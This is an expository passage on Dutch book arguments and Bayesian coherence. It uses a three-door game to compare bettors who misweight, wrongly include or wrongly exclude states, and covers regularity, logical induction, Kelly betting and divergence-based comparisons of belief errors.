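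Pettigrew says little about what it takes to rule out a world. He suggests that a person might do so through a reliable process, such as careful observation or proof, that leaves a set of worlds excluding it. If so, a bettor who read the instructions carelessly may not have ruled out A. Vineberg points to a similar gap in the idea that a sure loss is one that somebody could foresee. It is unclear whether the agent must be able to foresee the loss or whether it is enough that the bookmaker can.

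### Two prices for the same thing

Another reply to Mahtani is that the agent's fault is inconsistency, not the loss itself. According to Skyrms, the laws of probability are conditions for evaluating bets consistently "no matter how described". Brad Armendt calls the fault divided-mind inconsistency: giving two different evaluations to the same thing at the same time. The woman who gave 0.6 to both rain and no rain has this fault, because she overpaid for a dollar when it was split into two tickets.

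Two prices for one thing are harder to find in the second bettor's beliefs. He values a ticket on A at 2 cents and would value a blank piece of paper at nothing. If he doesn't know the host's procedure, he thinks the ticket might pay, so the two are different things to him. If he does know it, he can tell that the ticket is as worthless as the paper, so he has priced the same payoff in two ways. This reply therefore still requires a choice of which states to include, because that choice determines when two bets are the same.

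Hájek raises this difficulty for bets on logical truths. Bets on two logically equivalent sentences pay off alike in every logically possible world. But a person who prices those bets differently may not have noticed the equivalence, which looks more like an omission than a contradiction.

David Christensen thinks that talk of evaluations puts the fault in the wrong place. If someone is more confident of P than of "P or Q", her beliefs seem to be at fault, not her preferences. He therefore starts with people who care only about money and value it in proportion to its amount. Their beliefs "sanction as fair" certain bets, whether or not they ever place them. Christensen concludes that if logic alone guarantees that such bets would leave the person worse off, her beliefs are defective. He extends this conclusion to people who care about other things.

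The second bettor passes Christensen's test because logic alone does not determine how the host behaves. He fails only if we add the host's procedure as a premise, which again amounts to leaving A out of the set.

### Incoherence and self-doubt

Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, accepts that some Dutch books reveal no incoherence and offers a test for identifying them. The test is to hold a person's bets fixed and check how they would turn out in other possible worlds, including worlds where she has different beliefs. If the bets lose in every possible world, her beliefs are incoherent. If they lose only in worlds where she has the beliefs that made her accept them, the book may reveal only what Briggs calls self-doubt, the suspicion that one's own beliefs are incoherent.

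Suppose a woman's probabilities for rain and no rain add up to 1, but she isn't sure of this and gives a probability of 0.2 to the hypothesis that they add up to 1.10. She will regard as fair a bet that wins her 8 cents if the hypothesis is true and loses her 2 cents if it is false. If it is true, the bookmaker can also sell her $1 tickets on rain and on no rain for a total of $1.10. She then loses 10 cents on the tickets and wins 8 cents on the bet, so she seems bound to lose 2 cents whether the hypothesis is true or false.

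We can now apply Briggs's test. Her actual probabilities add up to 1, so the prices she would really pay for the two weather tickets total exactly a dollar. If her bets are settled at those prices in a world where the hypothesis is true, the weather tickets cancel out and she wins 8 cents. Because she comes out ahead in a possible world, the book does not show that she is incoherent.

Briggs uses the distinction to defend conditionalization without defending van Fraassen's principle that people should trust their later beliefs. The book against someone who fails to conditionalize makes her lose money in every world where her evidence is true, whatever she believes there, but the book against someone who violates van Fraassen's principle depends on what she will later believe. A man who has just taken a drug that will make him sure he can fly is right to suspect that he is about to stop updating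 properly.

An agent should follow van Fraassen's principle only if he is certain that he will conditionalize on true evidence. Otherwise he should correct for the errors he expects. In one of Briggs's examples, a person is 90 percent sure that a magician knows how a coin landed, and she expects him to talk her into certainty about whatever he reports. Her current probability for heads, conditional on her becoming certain of heads, should be only 0.95. This is the 0.9 probability that the magician knows, plus a 0.05 probability that he doesn't know but guesses correctly.

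Whether the second bettor fits either of Briggs's categories depends on whether worlds where the car is behind A count as possible. His loss doesn't come from self-doubt, because his bet is about the car and not his own beliefs. He wins 50 if the host has slipped and the car is behind A, and he loses in every other world, so he is incoherent if such worlds are ruled out but not if they count.

In defending conditionalization, Briggs also leaves out the worlds where the agent is mistaken about what she has learned. One could leave out every world where the host breaks his rule, but only if the bettor can't be mistaken about the rule either. It is reasonable to assume that he can't be mistaken about which door he watched the host open, but it is a much stronger assumption that he can't be mistaken about how the host chooses.

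### Impossibilities that are hard to detect

A bettor may have enough information to rule out a state but not yet have worked out that it is impossible. The usual Dutch book argument counts only logically possible worlds, so it implies that anyone less than certain of a logical truth is irrational, even if they have not yet worked it out. Pettigrew's example is a first-year student who has just learned to draw up truth tables and is checking the formula ((p → q) → p) → p, known as Peirce's law. It seems reasonable for her to start out unsure and grow more confident with each of the four rows.

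Hacking's solution is to count a world as possible until the agent rules it out, even if it is logically impossible. De Finetti's theorem works for these worlds too. Suppose an agent gives sentence X a probability of 0.3 and sentence Y a probability of 0.4. A third sentence, Z, means "X or Y", but she has not noticed this. The table shows which probabilities for Z are safe from a bookmaker as she learns more.

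| What she has worked out | Combinations of true and false still open | Safe probabilities for Z |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about how the sentences are connected | 8 | 0 to 1 |
| Z means "X or Y" | 4 | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| X and Y also can't both be true | 3 | 0.7 only |

If she gives Z a probability of 0.2, she is safe in the first row, even though Z is logically at least as probable as Y. Once she sees what Z means, the same probability exposes her to a certain loss. She will buy a dollar ticket on Y for 40 cents and sell one on Z for 20 cents. Whenever the Y ticket pays her a dollar, she owes a dollar on the Z ticket, so she loses at least the 20-cent difference in price.

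Now suppose that the second bettor has the host's instructions, but they run to several pages and he has not worked out what they imply. The instructions logically exclude A, so the ticket on A is worthless. He therefore fails by the usual standard, but he passes by Hacking's until he works out that A is excluded.

This may seem to reward laziness. Pettigrew, following Hacking, answers with I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that a person who has to make a decision can never expect to do worse by getting free information first. Reasoning takes time and effort, but a person should still do it if the expected benefit to his later decisions outweighs them.

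For example, suppose the second bettor thinks there is an even chance that the instructions exclude A, and would give A a probability of 0.04 if they don't. His overall probability for A is then 0.02. The bookmaker makes her usual offer of 50 against 1. If he answers at once, he accepts and expects to gain 0.02. If he reads the instructions first, he will refuse the bet if they exclude A and otherwise accept it, with an expected gain of 0.04 × 50 − 0.96 × 1 = 1.04. The average of the two cases is 0.52, so reading the instructions is worth 0.50 to him. He is open to criticism for skipping them if he values the time it would take at less than that. If the offer were only 50 cents against 1 cent, reading them would be worth half a cent, and he could reasonably skip them.

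The same answer explains why one person's ignorance can be worse than another's. A logic teacher who doubts a simple theorem has less excuse than a student, because the teacher could check it with almost no effort. A being that could reason instantly and without effort would have no excuse, and Pettigrew concludes that it should be certain of every logical truth.

Vineberg describes a case where avoiding certain losses would be a bad guide to belief. A woman has to post odds on a sentence, and her opponent will choose which side of the bet to take. She knows that the sentence is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, but has no idea which. If she posts 1/2 and her opponent knows the answer, she is certain to lose 50 cents on a dollar ticket. If she posts 0 or 1, she has an even chance of losing nothing or losing a dollar. Her average loss is 50 cents either way, and 1/2 describes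 what she knows much better. No single bet makes her lose in both cases, so her opponent has to know the answer before choosing a side to guarantee that she loses.

### Losses that add up over time

Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors set out a different test in *Logical Induction* (2016). They imagine a market that posts a price every day for a ticket on each mathematical sentence. A ticket pays a dollar if its sentence is true, and its price stands for the market's probability for that sentence. A computer program publishes a growing list of theorems. A world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence that respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". Each day, a world counts as possible if it agrees with everything on the list so far. A world with a deeper contradiction can still count as possible until the list rules it out.

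A trader in this market is a strategy for buying and selling that a reasonably fast program can carry out. On each day, the trader's holdings have a value in every world that still counts on that day. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed limit but can rise without limit. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no trader exploits it. "Logical Induction" proves that some algorithm for setting prices meets the criterion, although it is far too slow to use.

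Suppose the second bettor prices tickets at 2 cents on each of an endless series of logically false claims. A trader sells 50 tickets on the first claim and collects a dollar. Until the program refutes the claim, there is a world where the trader owes 50 dollars and is 49 dollars down. After the refutation, the trader keeps the dollar and moves on to the next claim. Because only one claim is open at a time, the trader is never more than 49 dollars down in any world that counts, and the profits grow by a dollar with each refutation. The second bettor therefore fails this test as well.

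He fails it only because he keeps making the same mistake. Buying one worthless ticket, or a thousand, would not make him fail, since the trader's profit would have an upper limit. He could even make infinitely many mistakes and still pass, if they shrank fast enough. If he gave successive false claims probabilities of 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and so on, a trader who could afford to lose one dollar and reinvested every gain would make only about 4 cents from them in total. By contrast, he fails Catonini and Lanzani's test as soon as he buys the first ticket, however little he pays for it.

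The restriction to fast traders also matters. Consider digits of pi so far along that no fast program can work them out before the day's trading ends. For each digit, nine of the ten values are logically impossible. A bookmaker who knew the digits could sell a worthless ticket every day to anyone who gave each value a probability of 0.1. However, as long as the digits look random to every fast program, no trader can pick out the worthless tickets in time. Garrabrant and his co-authors show that, for sequences like this, the prices must settle at about 10 cents. But if a fast program can list a series of false claims in advance, their prices must approach zero, even if the refutations come much later.

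## What happens when a possible state is wrongly ruled out?

The third bettor has noticed that the host usually opens the door just before the car in the cycle, and he thinks the host always does this. When door a opens, he is certain that the car is behind B and gives C a probability of zero, although the correct probability is 1/3. Likewise, he is certain of C when door b opens and of A when door c opens. Giving probability zero to a state that is still possible is called *false exclusion*.

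A bookmaker cannot build a sure-loss book against the agent. His three posteriors average to the uniform prior, his likelihoods add up to 1 over the doors the host actually opens, and he never believes in an impossible state, so he meets every condition of Theorem 1. After door a opens, he accepts a bet only if it pays him something when the car is behind B, and it may well be there.

He will nevertheless accept some terrible bets. Suppose the bookmaker offers him a bet that gains him 1 if the car is behind B and loses him K if it is behind C. He values this bet at 1, however large K is. She can make matching offers at the other doors.

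| Door opened | Car behind A | Car behind B | Car behind C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0 | +1 | −K |
| b | −K | 0 | +1 |
| c | +1 | −K | 0 |

Wherever the car is, he wins 1 two times in three and loses K one time in three, so his average payoff is

2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × K = (2 − K)/3

With K = 3, he loses 1/3 on average in every state. With K = 1,001, he loses an average of 333.

The second bettor, who believes in an impossible state, loses every time, but his loss is limited if he won't believe in payouts above some amount. The third bettor will risk any amount for a gain of 1, which the bookmaker can easily pay, so only his own wealth and credit limit his loss. Risk aversion doesn't protect him, because he is certain of winning. If he has 100 and logarithmic utility, he will stake 99 to win a cent.

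To profit on average, the bookmaker has to know that C is possible after a opens, but she needs only a rough idea of how likely it is. For example, if the car is behind B, she profits if the host opens c more often than once in K + 1 games. With K = 999, once in 500 games would be enough.

False exclusion does not always allow an expected-loss book. Suppose a man understands the host perfectly but is certain from the start, for no reason, that the car is behind B. He also gives C a probability of zero when a opens, and he accepts the same bet. But if the car is behind B, he wins whenever he bets on B. If b opens, he has to give up B, and a lexicographic prior can specify what he believes instead. By Theorem 2, he is then safe from every expected-loss book. The third bettor is not safe, because no prior could make him certain of B over C, C over A and A over B.

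### Bets that can lose but cannot win

The third bettor is safe from a certain loss only because, under Catonini and Lanzani's rule, he declines bets that he values at exactly zero. If he accepted them, the bookmaker could reduce his reward from 1 to 0 and have a sure-loss book. She can get him to accept by adding a cent, but then he might win.

Abner Shimony and John Kemeny both proposed a stricter standard in 1955. According to *On Falling Short of Strict Coherence* (1968), Shimony called it coherence and Kemeny called it strict fairness, but it became known as *strict coherence*. *Strict Coherence on Many-Valued Events*, by Flaminio, Hosni and Montagna, defines betting prices as strictly coherent if any set of stakes that could lose money could also make money. A price of zero on a possible event fails this test, because someone who gives away a ticket on the event can't gain and has to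 pay out if the event occurs.

Shimony proved that strictly coherent prices on a finite algebra of events obey the laws of probability and give zero only to contradictions. Kemeny proved the converse. Rudolf Carnap had called such probabilities regular, and *regularity* is the principle that every possible state should get a positive probability.

People can violate regularity without explicitly giving anything a probability of zero. In an example from *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018), a blog post by Pettigrew, a person is exactly as confident that tomorrow will be rainy as that it will be both rainy and hot. Say both probabilities are 1/2. She will sell a bet for 5 pounds that pays 10 pounds if it is rainy, and buy one for 5 pounds that pays 10 pounds if it is rainy and hot. She loses 10 pounds if it is rainy but not hot, and otherwise breaks even. Her two probabilities imply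 that a rainy day that isn't hot has probability zero, although she may never have considered that possibility by itself. Pettigrew proves that a bookmaker can find such bets against anyone whose probabilities cannot be extended to a regular probability function.

The statistician Dennis Lindley called a similar principle Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to consider that it might be mistaken. Lindley advised leaving a little probability, perhaps one in a million, for the moon being made of green cheese. Otherwise even astronauts returning with samples of the cheese could not change your mind.

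Pettigrew's post leaves open which states count as possible, and the answer determines which bettors in the door game violate regularity. If all three positions of the car count, regularity requires a positive probability for A even after door a opens, but giving A a positive probability then is the second bettor's mistake. If only B and C count, the third bettor violates regularity and the first does not. Under the version of strict coherence in Caves, Fuchs and Schack (2002), *Conditions for compatibility of quantum state assignments*, a person gives an outcome probability zero if and only if she believes it to be impossible. The third bettor meets this condition, because he mistakenly believes that the host follows a rule that excludes C.

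In a note to *An Improved Dutch Book Theorem for Conditionalization*, Rescorla agrees with Hájek that it is not worrying in itself to be open to bets that can lose but cannot win, and he finds Shimony's argument for regularity unconvincing. De Finetti wasn't persuaded by strict coherence either.

### Regularity with infinitely many states

With three doors, an agent can give every state a positive probability. This is impossible for the exact position of a point on a ruler if probabilities are ordinary numbers. At most one point can have a probability above 1/2, at most two above 1/3, and so on. Listing these groups in order would cover every point with positive probability, but a ruler has too many points to fit in any list, even an infinite one.

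In *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization*, Rescorla regards this as a serious objection because scientists constantly estimate continuous quantities, such as a star's mass or a robot's location. Their models give probability zero to almost every exact value, including the true one.

Brian Skyrms has suggested allowing infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. In 2007, Timothy Williamson argued that even these are too large for some possible events. Let p be the probability that a fair coin lands heads on every toss of an infinite series. The first toss must land heads, which has probability 1/2, and so must all the later ones. But the later tosses are also an infinite series, so the probability that they all land heads should also be p. Then p = p/2, which is true only if p is zero.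 Some defenders of infinitesimals reply that the two series need not have the same probability, because one contains a toss that the other lacks.

Another reply is that nobody learns an exact value. Instruments measure a length to within some margin of error, and a continuous distribution can give every such interval a positive probability. This suggests a weaker regularity condition that applies to intervals, not points. Rescorla has some sympathy with this reply but insists that exact observations are a useful idealization in many sciences.

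If possible events can have probability zero, their probabilities alone don't distinguish them from impossible ones. Yet a rational person seems to be more confident that a dart will hit a particular point than that it will both hit and miss the board. De Finetti, Hájek and Kenny Easwaran have suggested also considering conditional probabilities and whether one event includes another. For example, given that one of these two events happened, the dart certainly hit the point. Thong (2023) accepts that these proposals rank possible events above impossible ones, but argues that they go wrong when comparing mutually exclusive possible events with equal positive probabilities.

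Hájek's objection that regularity conflicts with conditionalization applies to finite cases too, and Rescorla concludes that anyone sympathetic to conditionalization should reject regularity. But under Shimony's axiom in *Coherence and the axioms of confirmation* (1955), a hypothesis has probability 1 given some evidence if and only if the evidence entails it, so a person who has learned E may be certain of E. Richard Jeffrey answered that experience rarely justifies complete certainty, and that people should usually raise their probability for E without taking it to 1.

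### What a zero does to learning

Under Bayes' rule, a state with a prior of zero keeps a posterior of zero, whatever the evidence. Suppose a woman is certain that a coin is fair, but it really lands heads three times in four. After 200 tosses with 150 heads, she is still certain that it is fair. If she had initially assigned a probability of one in a million to the coin's true bias, the same tosses would have raised it to more than 99.999 percent.

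The third bettor does worse. Suppose the car stays behind B while someone draws a new secret door for each round. The host opens a and then c, which rules out A and C, so the car must be behind B. But the third bettor thinks the host would have opened a again if the car were behind B, so he rules out B just when the evidence proves it. Bayes' rule then gives him no new probabilities. If he goes by the latest door, he becomes certain of A, which is impossible, and the bookmaker can make a sure profit from him.

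In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins compared two sets of probabilities for an endless series of observations, which we can take to be an agent's probabilities and the true ones. They proved that if the agent gives positive probability to every event whose true probability is positive, then, with true probability 1, the agent's predictions merge with the correct ones. This means that the largest difference between the agent's probabilities and the correct ones, across all future events, shrinks to zero as the evidence accumulates.

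This condition is easy to meet if there are finitely many states and the agent uses the true likelihoods. If she gives the true state a prior of w, her probability for any series of observations is at least w times the true probability. So if w is positive, even one in a million, her probability is positive whenever the true probability is.

When the evidence never ends, an error about likelihoods can amount to a false exclusion, even if every state has a positive prior. In the repeated game with the car behind B, the first bettor, who misweights the possible states, will eventually see both a and c open and correctly conclude that the car is behind B. But he will still think a and c are equally likely next time, when the true probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, so his predictions never merge with the truth. The event that a opens two thirds of the time in the long run has a true probability of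 1, but his model gives it probability 0.

### Two opposite requirements

To avoid a certain loss, an agent must assign positive probability only to states that are really possible, and she must assign it to all of them if she is also to be able to learn the truth.

| Belief after a opens | Support | Only possible states? | All possible states? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First bettor | B and C | yes | yes |
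| Second bettor | A, B and C | no | yes |
| Third bettor | B | yes | no |

A belief meets both demands only if its support is exactly the set of possible states. If an agent accepted bets that she valued at zero, she would need such a belief just to avoid a certain loss, because a bookmaker could then also exploit her if she wrongly ruled out a possible state.

An agent who doesn't know whether a state is possible can't be sure of meeting both demands. Suppose she follows Lindley's advice and gives a probability of one in a million to the moon being made of cheese. If that is impossible, a bookmaker could take a dollar from her by promising her more than 999,999 dollars if the moon is made of cheese. If she gives it zero probability, she is safe from that bet, but she will never learn that the moon is made of cheese if it is.

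People can sometimes get closer to the right support by sharing what they know. In an example from Caves and colleagues (with names added here), two people see different sides of a die whose opposite faces add up to seven. Alice sees four dots on the north face, so she knows that the top face shows 1, 2, 5 or 6. Bob sees one dot on the east face, so he knows that the top shows 2, 3, 4 or 5. Together they can conclude that it shows 2 or 5, though they may still disagree about which is more likely. Now a third person, looking from across the room, thinks he sees five dots on the south face, which really shows three. He is certain that the top shows neither 2 nor 5, the only two numbers it could be.

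### Certainty about something false

Rescorla calls this mistake misplaced certainty, which means giving probability 1 to something false. For example, a navigator might misjudge her distance from a landmark and then use the wrong distance to calculate her position. Lewis's argument for conditionalization assumes that misplaced certainty never occurs, and his bets can fail if it does.

In the earlier example of Lewis's argument, the bookmaker sells a man a one-dollar ticket on X for 79 cents, refundable if E is false, and buys it back for 61 cents when he becomes certain of E. If he is wrong about E and X is also false, she refunds his 79 cents and he keeps the 61 cents.

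*Non-Factive Kolmogorov Conditionalization* (Rescorla, 2023) makes the second deal conditional on E as well, so in this example the bookmaker cancels both deals if E is false. A man who is certain of E doesn't mind this condition. If he becomes certain that E is false, she makes him the same offer and adds a cent that he keeps in any case. He then expects her to cancel the deal, so he accepts it for the free cent. At the start, she also offers him a side bet that wins him 9 cents if E is true and costs him 8 cents if it is false. Overall, he loses 8 cents if E is true and 7 cents if E is false, whatever he has become certain of.

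When certainties may be false, Rescorla counts a set of bets as a sure loss only if it loses money for every combination of what the agent becomes certain of and what is actually true. The older definition required a loss only in the combinations where the agent's new certainties are true. In a grid with the possible certainties along one side and the possible truths along the other, those combinations form the diagonal.

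Rescorla proves that a bookmaker can build such a book against anyone who keeps his new certainties but does not update by a generalized form of conditionalization, and cannot build one against anyone who follows that rule. The rule, due to Andrey Kolmogorov, also covers evidence that had a prior probability of zero, such as the exact value of a continuous quantity. An agent who follows it can become certain of a value he had given probability zero, because he has planned what to believe after each possible observation. However, the rule does not always exist, and it can leave the agent free to choose among infinitely many plans, because plans may differ on evidence whose total probability is zero. Rescorla also does not claim that his theorems make the rule a requirement of rationality.

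Rescorla assumes that the bookmaker becomes certain of the same things as the agent, because otherwise she could profit just by being better informed. Suppose a man who understands how the host behaves mishears him and becomes certain that b is open, when a is. He then gives A, B and C probabilities of 1/3, 0 and 2/3. A bookmaker who heard correctly can offer him a bet that wins him 3 if the car is behind A and costs him 1 if it is anywhere else. He values the bet at 1/3 and accepts it, but he is bound to lose. She profits only because she heard correctly, and his way of updating may be faultless.

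If the bookmaker has also misheard, neither of them has any reason to rule out A. The man's mistake is then to rule out B, even though people sometimes mishear. This is a false exclusion, like the third bettor's. By Rescorla's theorem, it does not expose him to a certain loss if he conditionalizes, but he will still bet everything he owns against B to win a cent.

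## Which of these errors does the most damage?

In the earlier sections, the bookmaker tailored her bets to each bettor's mistake. To see what the mistakes cost when the bets aren't tailored, suppose the three bettors play repeatedly. In each round, the organisers hide the car behind a random door, the host opens a door, and a seller offers tickets on all three positions. Each bettor splits his whole wealth between the tickets in proportion to his probabilities. When door a opens, the first bettor (who misweights the possible states) puts half his money on B and half on C. The second (who believes in an impossible state) puts 2 percent on A, 66 percent on B and 32 percent on C. The third (who wrongly excludes a possible state) puts everything on B.

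This is Kelly betting, which John Kelly analysed in 1956. It divides a bettor's wealth between the tickets in the way that gives the fastest long-run growth according to his own probabilities. It suits someone with logarithmic utility. A risk-neutral bettor would instead put everything on the ticket he thought was the best value.

### Growth and divergence

If a ticket on state s pays o(s) per dollar, a bettor who gives s probability q(s) ends the round with q(s) × o(s) times his wealth. Someone with the correct probability p(s) ends it with p(s) × o(s) times his. The odds cancel, so the bettor's wealth as a share of the correct bettor's changes by a factor of q(s)/p(s). When a opens, the factors are:

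| | Car behind B (probability 2/3) | Car behind C (probability 1/3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First bettor | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Second bettor | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Third bettor | 1.5 | 0 |

The same factors apply when b or c opens, with the doors moved round the cycle.

Over many rounds, what matters is the average logarithm of these factors. With its sign reversed, this is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* of the bettor's probabilities from the correct ones:

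D(p, q) = Σ p(s) log(p(s)/q(s)), summing over all states s

States with p(s) = 0 contribute nothing to the sum. If q(s) = 0 for a state that can occur, the divergence is infinite. For the first two bettors, using natural logarithms,

first: 2/3 × log(4/3) + 1/3 × log(2/3) ≈ 0.057

second: 2/3 × log(0.667/0.66) + 1/3 × log(0.333/0.32) ≈ 0.020

| | Shortfall in log growth per round | Typical wealth after 100 rounds, relative to a correct bettor | Open to a certain loss? |
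| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First bettor | 0.057 | 0.35% | no |
| Second bettor | 0.020 | 13% | yes |
| Third bettor | infinite | nothing | no |

The bettor whom a bookmaker can force into a certain loss typically ends up about 38 times as rich as the first bettor, who is safe from one. The third bettor is also safe from a certain loss, but he has a one-in-three chance of losing everything in each round, so his chance of lasting ten rounds is less than 2 percent.

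The second bettor does fall behind the correct bettor in every round, since both of his factors are below 1, but never by more than 4 percent in any round. The first bettor gains ground in a third of the rounds and has about a 4 percent chance of being ahead of the correct bettor after 100. His average factor is 2/3 × 0.75 + 1/3 × 1.5 = 1. The third bettor's is also 1, and the second's is 0.98. In general, the average factor equals the total probability that a bettor gives to possible states, so it drops below 1 only if he gives some probability to an impossible one. For the first and third bettors, a few very lucky runs keep the average at 1, but in nearly all other runs they become poor.

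Which of the first two bettors does worse depends on how large their errors are. Someone who gives an impossible state probability e, but has the right odds between the others, falls short by −log(1 − e) per round, which is more than the first bettor does if e is above about 5.5 percent. A bettor who misweights only slightly, giving B probability 0.65 when a opens, falls short by 0.0006.

These shortfalls also depend on how the organisers place the car, whereas a Dutch book needs no probabilities for the states. If the organisers always put the car behind B, a bettor who knew this would stake everything on B. The first bettor would then fall short of him by 0.693 per round and the second by 0.657. The difference is still 0.036, and it stays the same however the organisers place the car, because the second bettor's advantage over the first, averaged over the doors the host may open, is the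 same for all three positions of the car.

### Who survives in a market

The second bettor can even make money from the first. Suppose that after door A opens, each puts a dollar into a pool, dividing it among the doors according to his beliefs. Those who backed the right door share the pool in proportion to their stakes on it. The second bettor gets back $1.14 if the car is behind B and $0.78 if it is behind C, an average gain of almost 2 cents, even though he wastes 2 cents on A.

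Lawrence Blume and David Easley (1992, 2006) and Alvaro Sandroni (2000) studied which traders keep their wealth in financial markets where traders disagree in this way. Suppose traders can buy a claim on every event, place the same value on the future and choose their savings optimally, and the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits. The traders whose beliefs diverge least from the truth then end up with all the wealth, whatever their attitude to risk. The second bettor would drive out the first, and a trader with the correct probabilities would drive out both. This result can fail if traders cannot buy claims on some events.

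### When the car stays where it is

The organisers hide the car afresh in each round, so the bettors can't learn where it is. Suppose instead that it stays behind B, as it did in the earlier repeated game. Robert Berk showed in 1966 that, as evidence of this kind accumulates, the beliefs of a Bayesian with a wrong model concentrate on the state or states whose likelihoods diverge least from the true process.

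The second bettor becomes almost certain of B because his likelihoods for B diverge from the host's true behaviour by only 0.020, compared with 1.43 for C and 2.11 for A. The first bettor also becomes almost certain of B, and for both the damage is mostly temporary. The third bettor's likelihoods diverge infinitely for all three states, so he has no best state to settle on.

An agent can settle on the model that diverges least from the truth and still make bad decisions. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, gives the example of a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. An agent considers only two models, in which the probability of heads is 0.9 or 0.4. He settles on 0.4 because its divergence is 0.081, compared with 0.311 for 0.9. He then bets on tails at even odds and loses an average of 0.2 per toss.

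Much of the work on wrong models is about where beliefs and behaviour settle in the long run, and Catonini and Lanzani point to surveys by Bohren and Hauser (2025) and Esponda and Pouzo (2026). Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023) study the related question of which wrong models last. They imagine generations of agents who each fit their model to the previous generation's data, with models that lead to better actions becoming more common. A new model that fits the data better may fail to spread if it leads its users to actions with lower payoffs. According to Catonini and Lanzani, the errors that expose an agent to Dutch books differ significantly from those that such selection removes, and their startup's error is an example.

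### Comparing errors across all decisions

Kelly betting is only one way to use a belief. In *Welfare Comparisons for Biased Learning*, Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2024) count one bias as more harmful than another only if it gives a lower average payoff, under the true probabilities, in every decision problem. They show that, with two states and a single piece of evidence, one bias is less harmful than another if its posterior always lies between the correct posterior and the other bias's posterior.

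To see why, suppose Ann's posterior is a weighted average of the correct one and Bob's, and they choose differently. Bob's choice is at least as good as Ann's by his own posterior. If it were also better by the correct posterior, it would be better by Ann's average of the two, and she would have chosen it. So Ann's choice is at least as good as Bob's by the correct posterior. This argument works for any number of states. In the door game, it shows that the first bettor, who gives B 1/2 when a opens, never does worse on average than the man who misapplies the original Monty Hall puzzle and gives it 4/9.

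It doesn't rank the three main bettors, because none of their posteriors lies between the correct one and another's. Each of them is the only one to accept some bad bet after a opens:

| Bet offered after a opens | Who accepts | Average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Win 3 if C, lose 2 if B | first bettor | −1/3 |
| Win 50 if A, lose 1 otherwise | second bettor | −1 |
| Win 1 if B, lose 3 if C | third bettor | −1/3 |

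Which bettor loses most therefore depends on the offers they get. The third bettor is in the most danger because he will risk so much on a bet like the last one.

With many pieces of evidence, the ranking can change. Suppose people are learning whether their ability is high or low, and good news is 80 percent likely if ability is high and 20 percent likely if it is low. In an experiment cited by Frick and colleagues, people gave good news 0.27 of its proper weight and bad news 0.17. The weight is the power to which the likelihood ratio is raised. Suppose a second group gives all news 0.1 of its proper weight. After one piece of news, the second group does worse than the first, or no better, in every decision problem. After enough news, the second group does better whenever the best choice depends on ability.

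The reason is that errors of the same proportion cancel out. Apart from the influence of the prior, the second group still leans towards high ability when most of the news is good and towards low ability when most of it is bad. The first group is undecided between high and low ability when only 39 percent of the news is good, so people with low ability more often get news that misleads them. In the long run, each additional piece of news reduces the chance of a wrong choice by about 20 percent in the second group and about 9 percent in the first. For the same reason, some large biases do less harm in the long run than others that are vanishingly small.

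Frick and colleagues assume that every signal can occur in every state, and that the agent knows this. Their rankings therefore compare different kinds of misweighting but don't cover impossible states or false exclusions.

### Overreaction and underreaction

von Beringe and Whitmeyer (2024), in *The Perils of Overreaction*, reach a verdict that at first seems to conflict with the results on certain losses. An agent *overreacts* if the correct posterior lies on the straight line between her prior and her own posterior, so that she has moved too far. She *underreacts* if her posterior lies between the prior and the correct posterior. An adversary, whom they call the principal, can make an overreacting agent's average loss as large as he likes. He cannot make an underreacting agent lose anything on average.

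Suppose a gem is equally likely to be real or fake, and a test gives the right answer four times in five. The correct probability that the gem is real is 0.8 after a positive test and 0.2 after a negative one. Only the agent sees the result, so the principal has to make the same offer either way.

An overreacting agent moves her probability that the gem is real to 0.9 after a positive test and 0.1 after a negative one. The principal offers her a bet that wins 1 if the gem is real and loses 5 if it is fake. After a positive test she accepts the bet because she values it at 0.4, but its correct value is −0.2. She refuses it after a negative test, so her average loss over the two results is 0.1. He can multiply the stakes by any positive number without changing her decision.

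An underreacting agent moves only to 0.7 after a positive test or 0.3 after a negative one. To exploit her, the principal needs a bet that she wrongly accepts after a negative test, such as one that wins 3 if the gem is real and loses 1 if it is fake. After a negative test, she values this bet at 0.2, and its correct value is −0.2. But she also accepts it after a positive test, when its correct value is 2.2, so she gains 1 on average.

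The same thing happens with any single bet. If an underreacting agent wrongly accepts a bet after some evidence, it must have looked good to her before the evidence, because her posterior lies between the prior and the correct posterior. Accepting it every time would then earn her money on average. If she refuses it after some other evidence, the bet looks even worse under the correct posterior than under hers, so refusing only saves her money. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer extend the result to menus of several bets by induction.

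### What each adversary can see

In the door game, nobody can overreact in this sense to the news that door a is open, because the correct probability of A is already zero and going further would make it negative. But a bettor can underreact, for instance by giving the prior a weight of 0.06 and the correct posterior a weight of 0.94. When door a opens, he gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.02, 0.647 and 0.333.

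The bookmaker can take money from the bettor for certain, but the principal cannot make him lose on average. When the bookmaker sees that door a is open, she offers her usual bet of 50 against 1 on A, which he accepts and loses. The principal would have to offer that bet whichever door was open. The bettor would also accept it after b and c, when the car may well be behind A, so he would gain an average of 16 per game.

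| | Bookmaker | Principal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Makes offers | before and after the evidence | only after the evidence |
| Sees the evidence | yes | no |
| Can vary the offer with the evidence | yes | no |
| Counts as success | a certain loss, or an average loss that is never negative for her in any state | an average loss over states and evidence, using a shared prior |

The difference in this case arises because the principal cannot see the evidence, since the bookmaker also makes the offer only after the door opens. Whether an excluded state makes a bettor vulnerable therefore depends on whether the other side knows which state the evidence has excluded. The gem buyer also loses some of her protection if the other side sees the test result. A bookmaker could offer her the bet of 3 against 1 on a real gem after a negative test, and on a fake one after a positive test. She would then lose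 0.2 on average whether the gem was real or fake, but she would not be certain to lose.

von Beringe and Whitmeyer suggest that safety may explain why people in experiments usually underreact when they know the prior and the quality of the evidence. That explanation is more convincing for people who have private information than for people who trade with others who have seen the same news.

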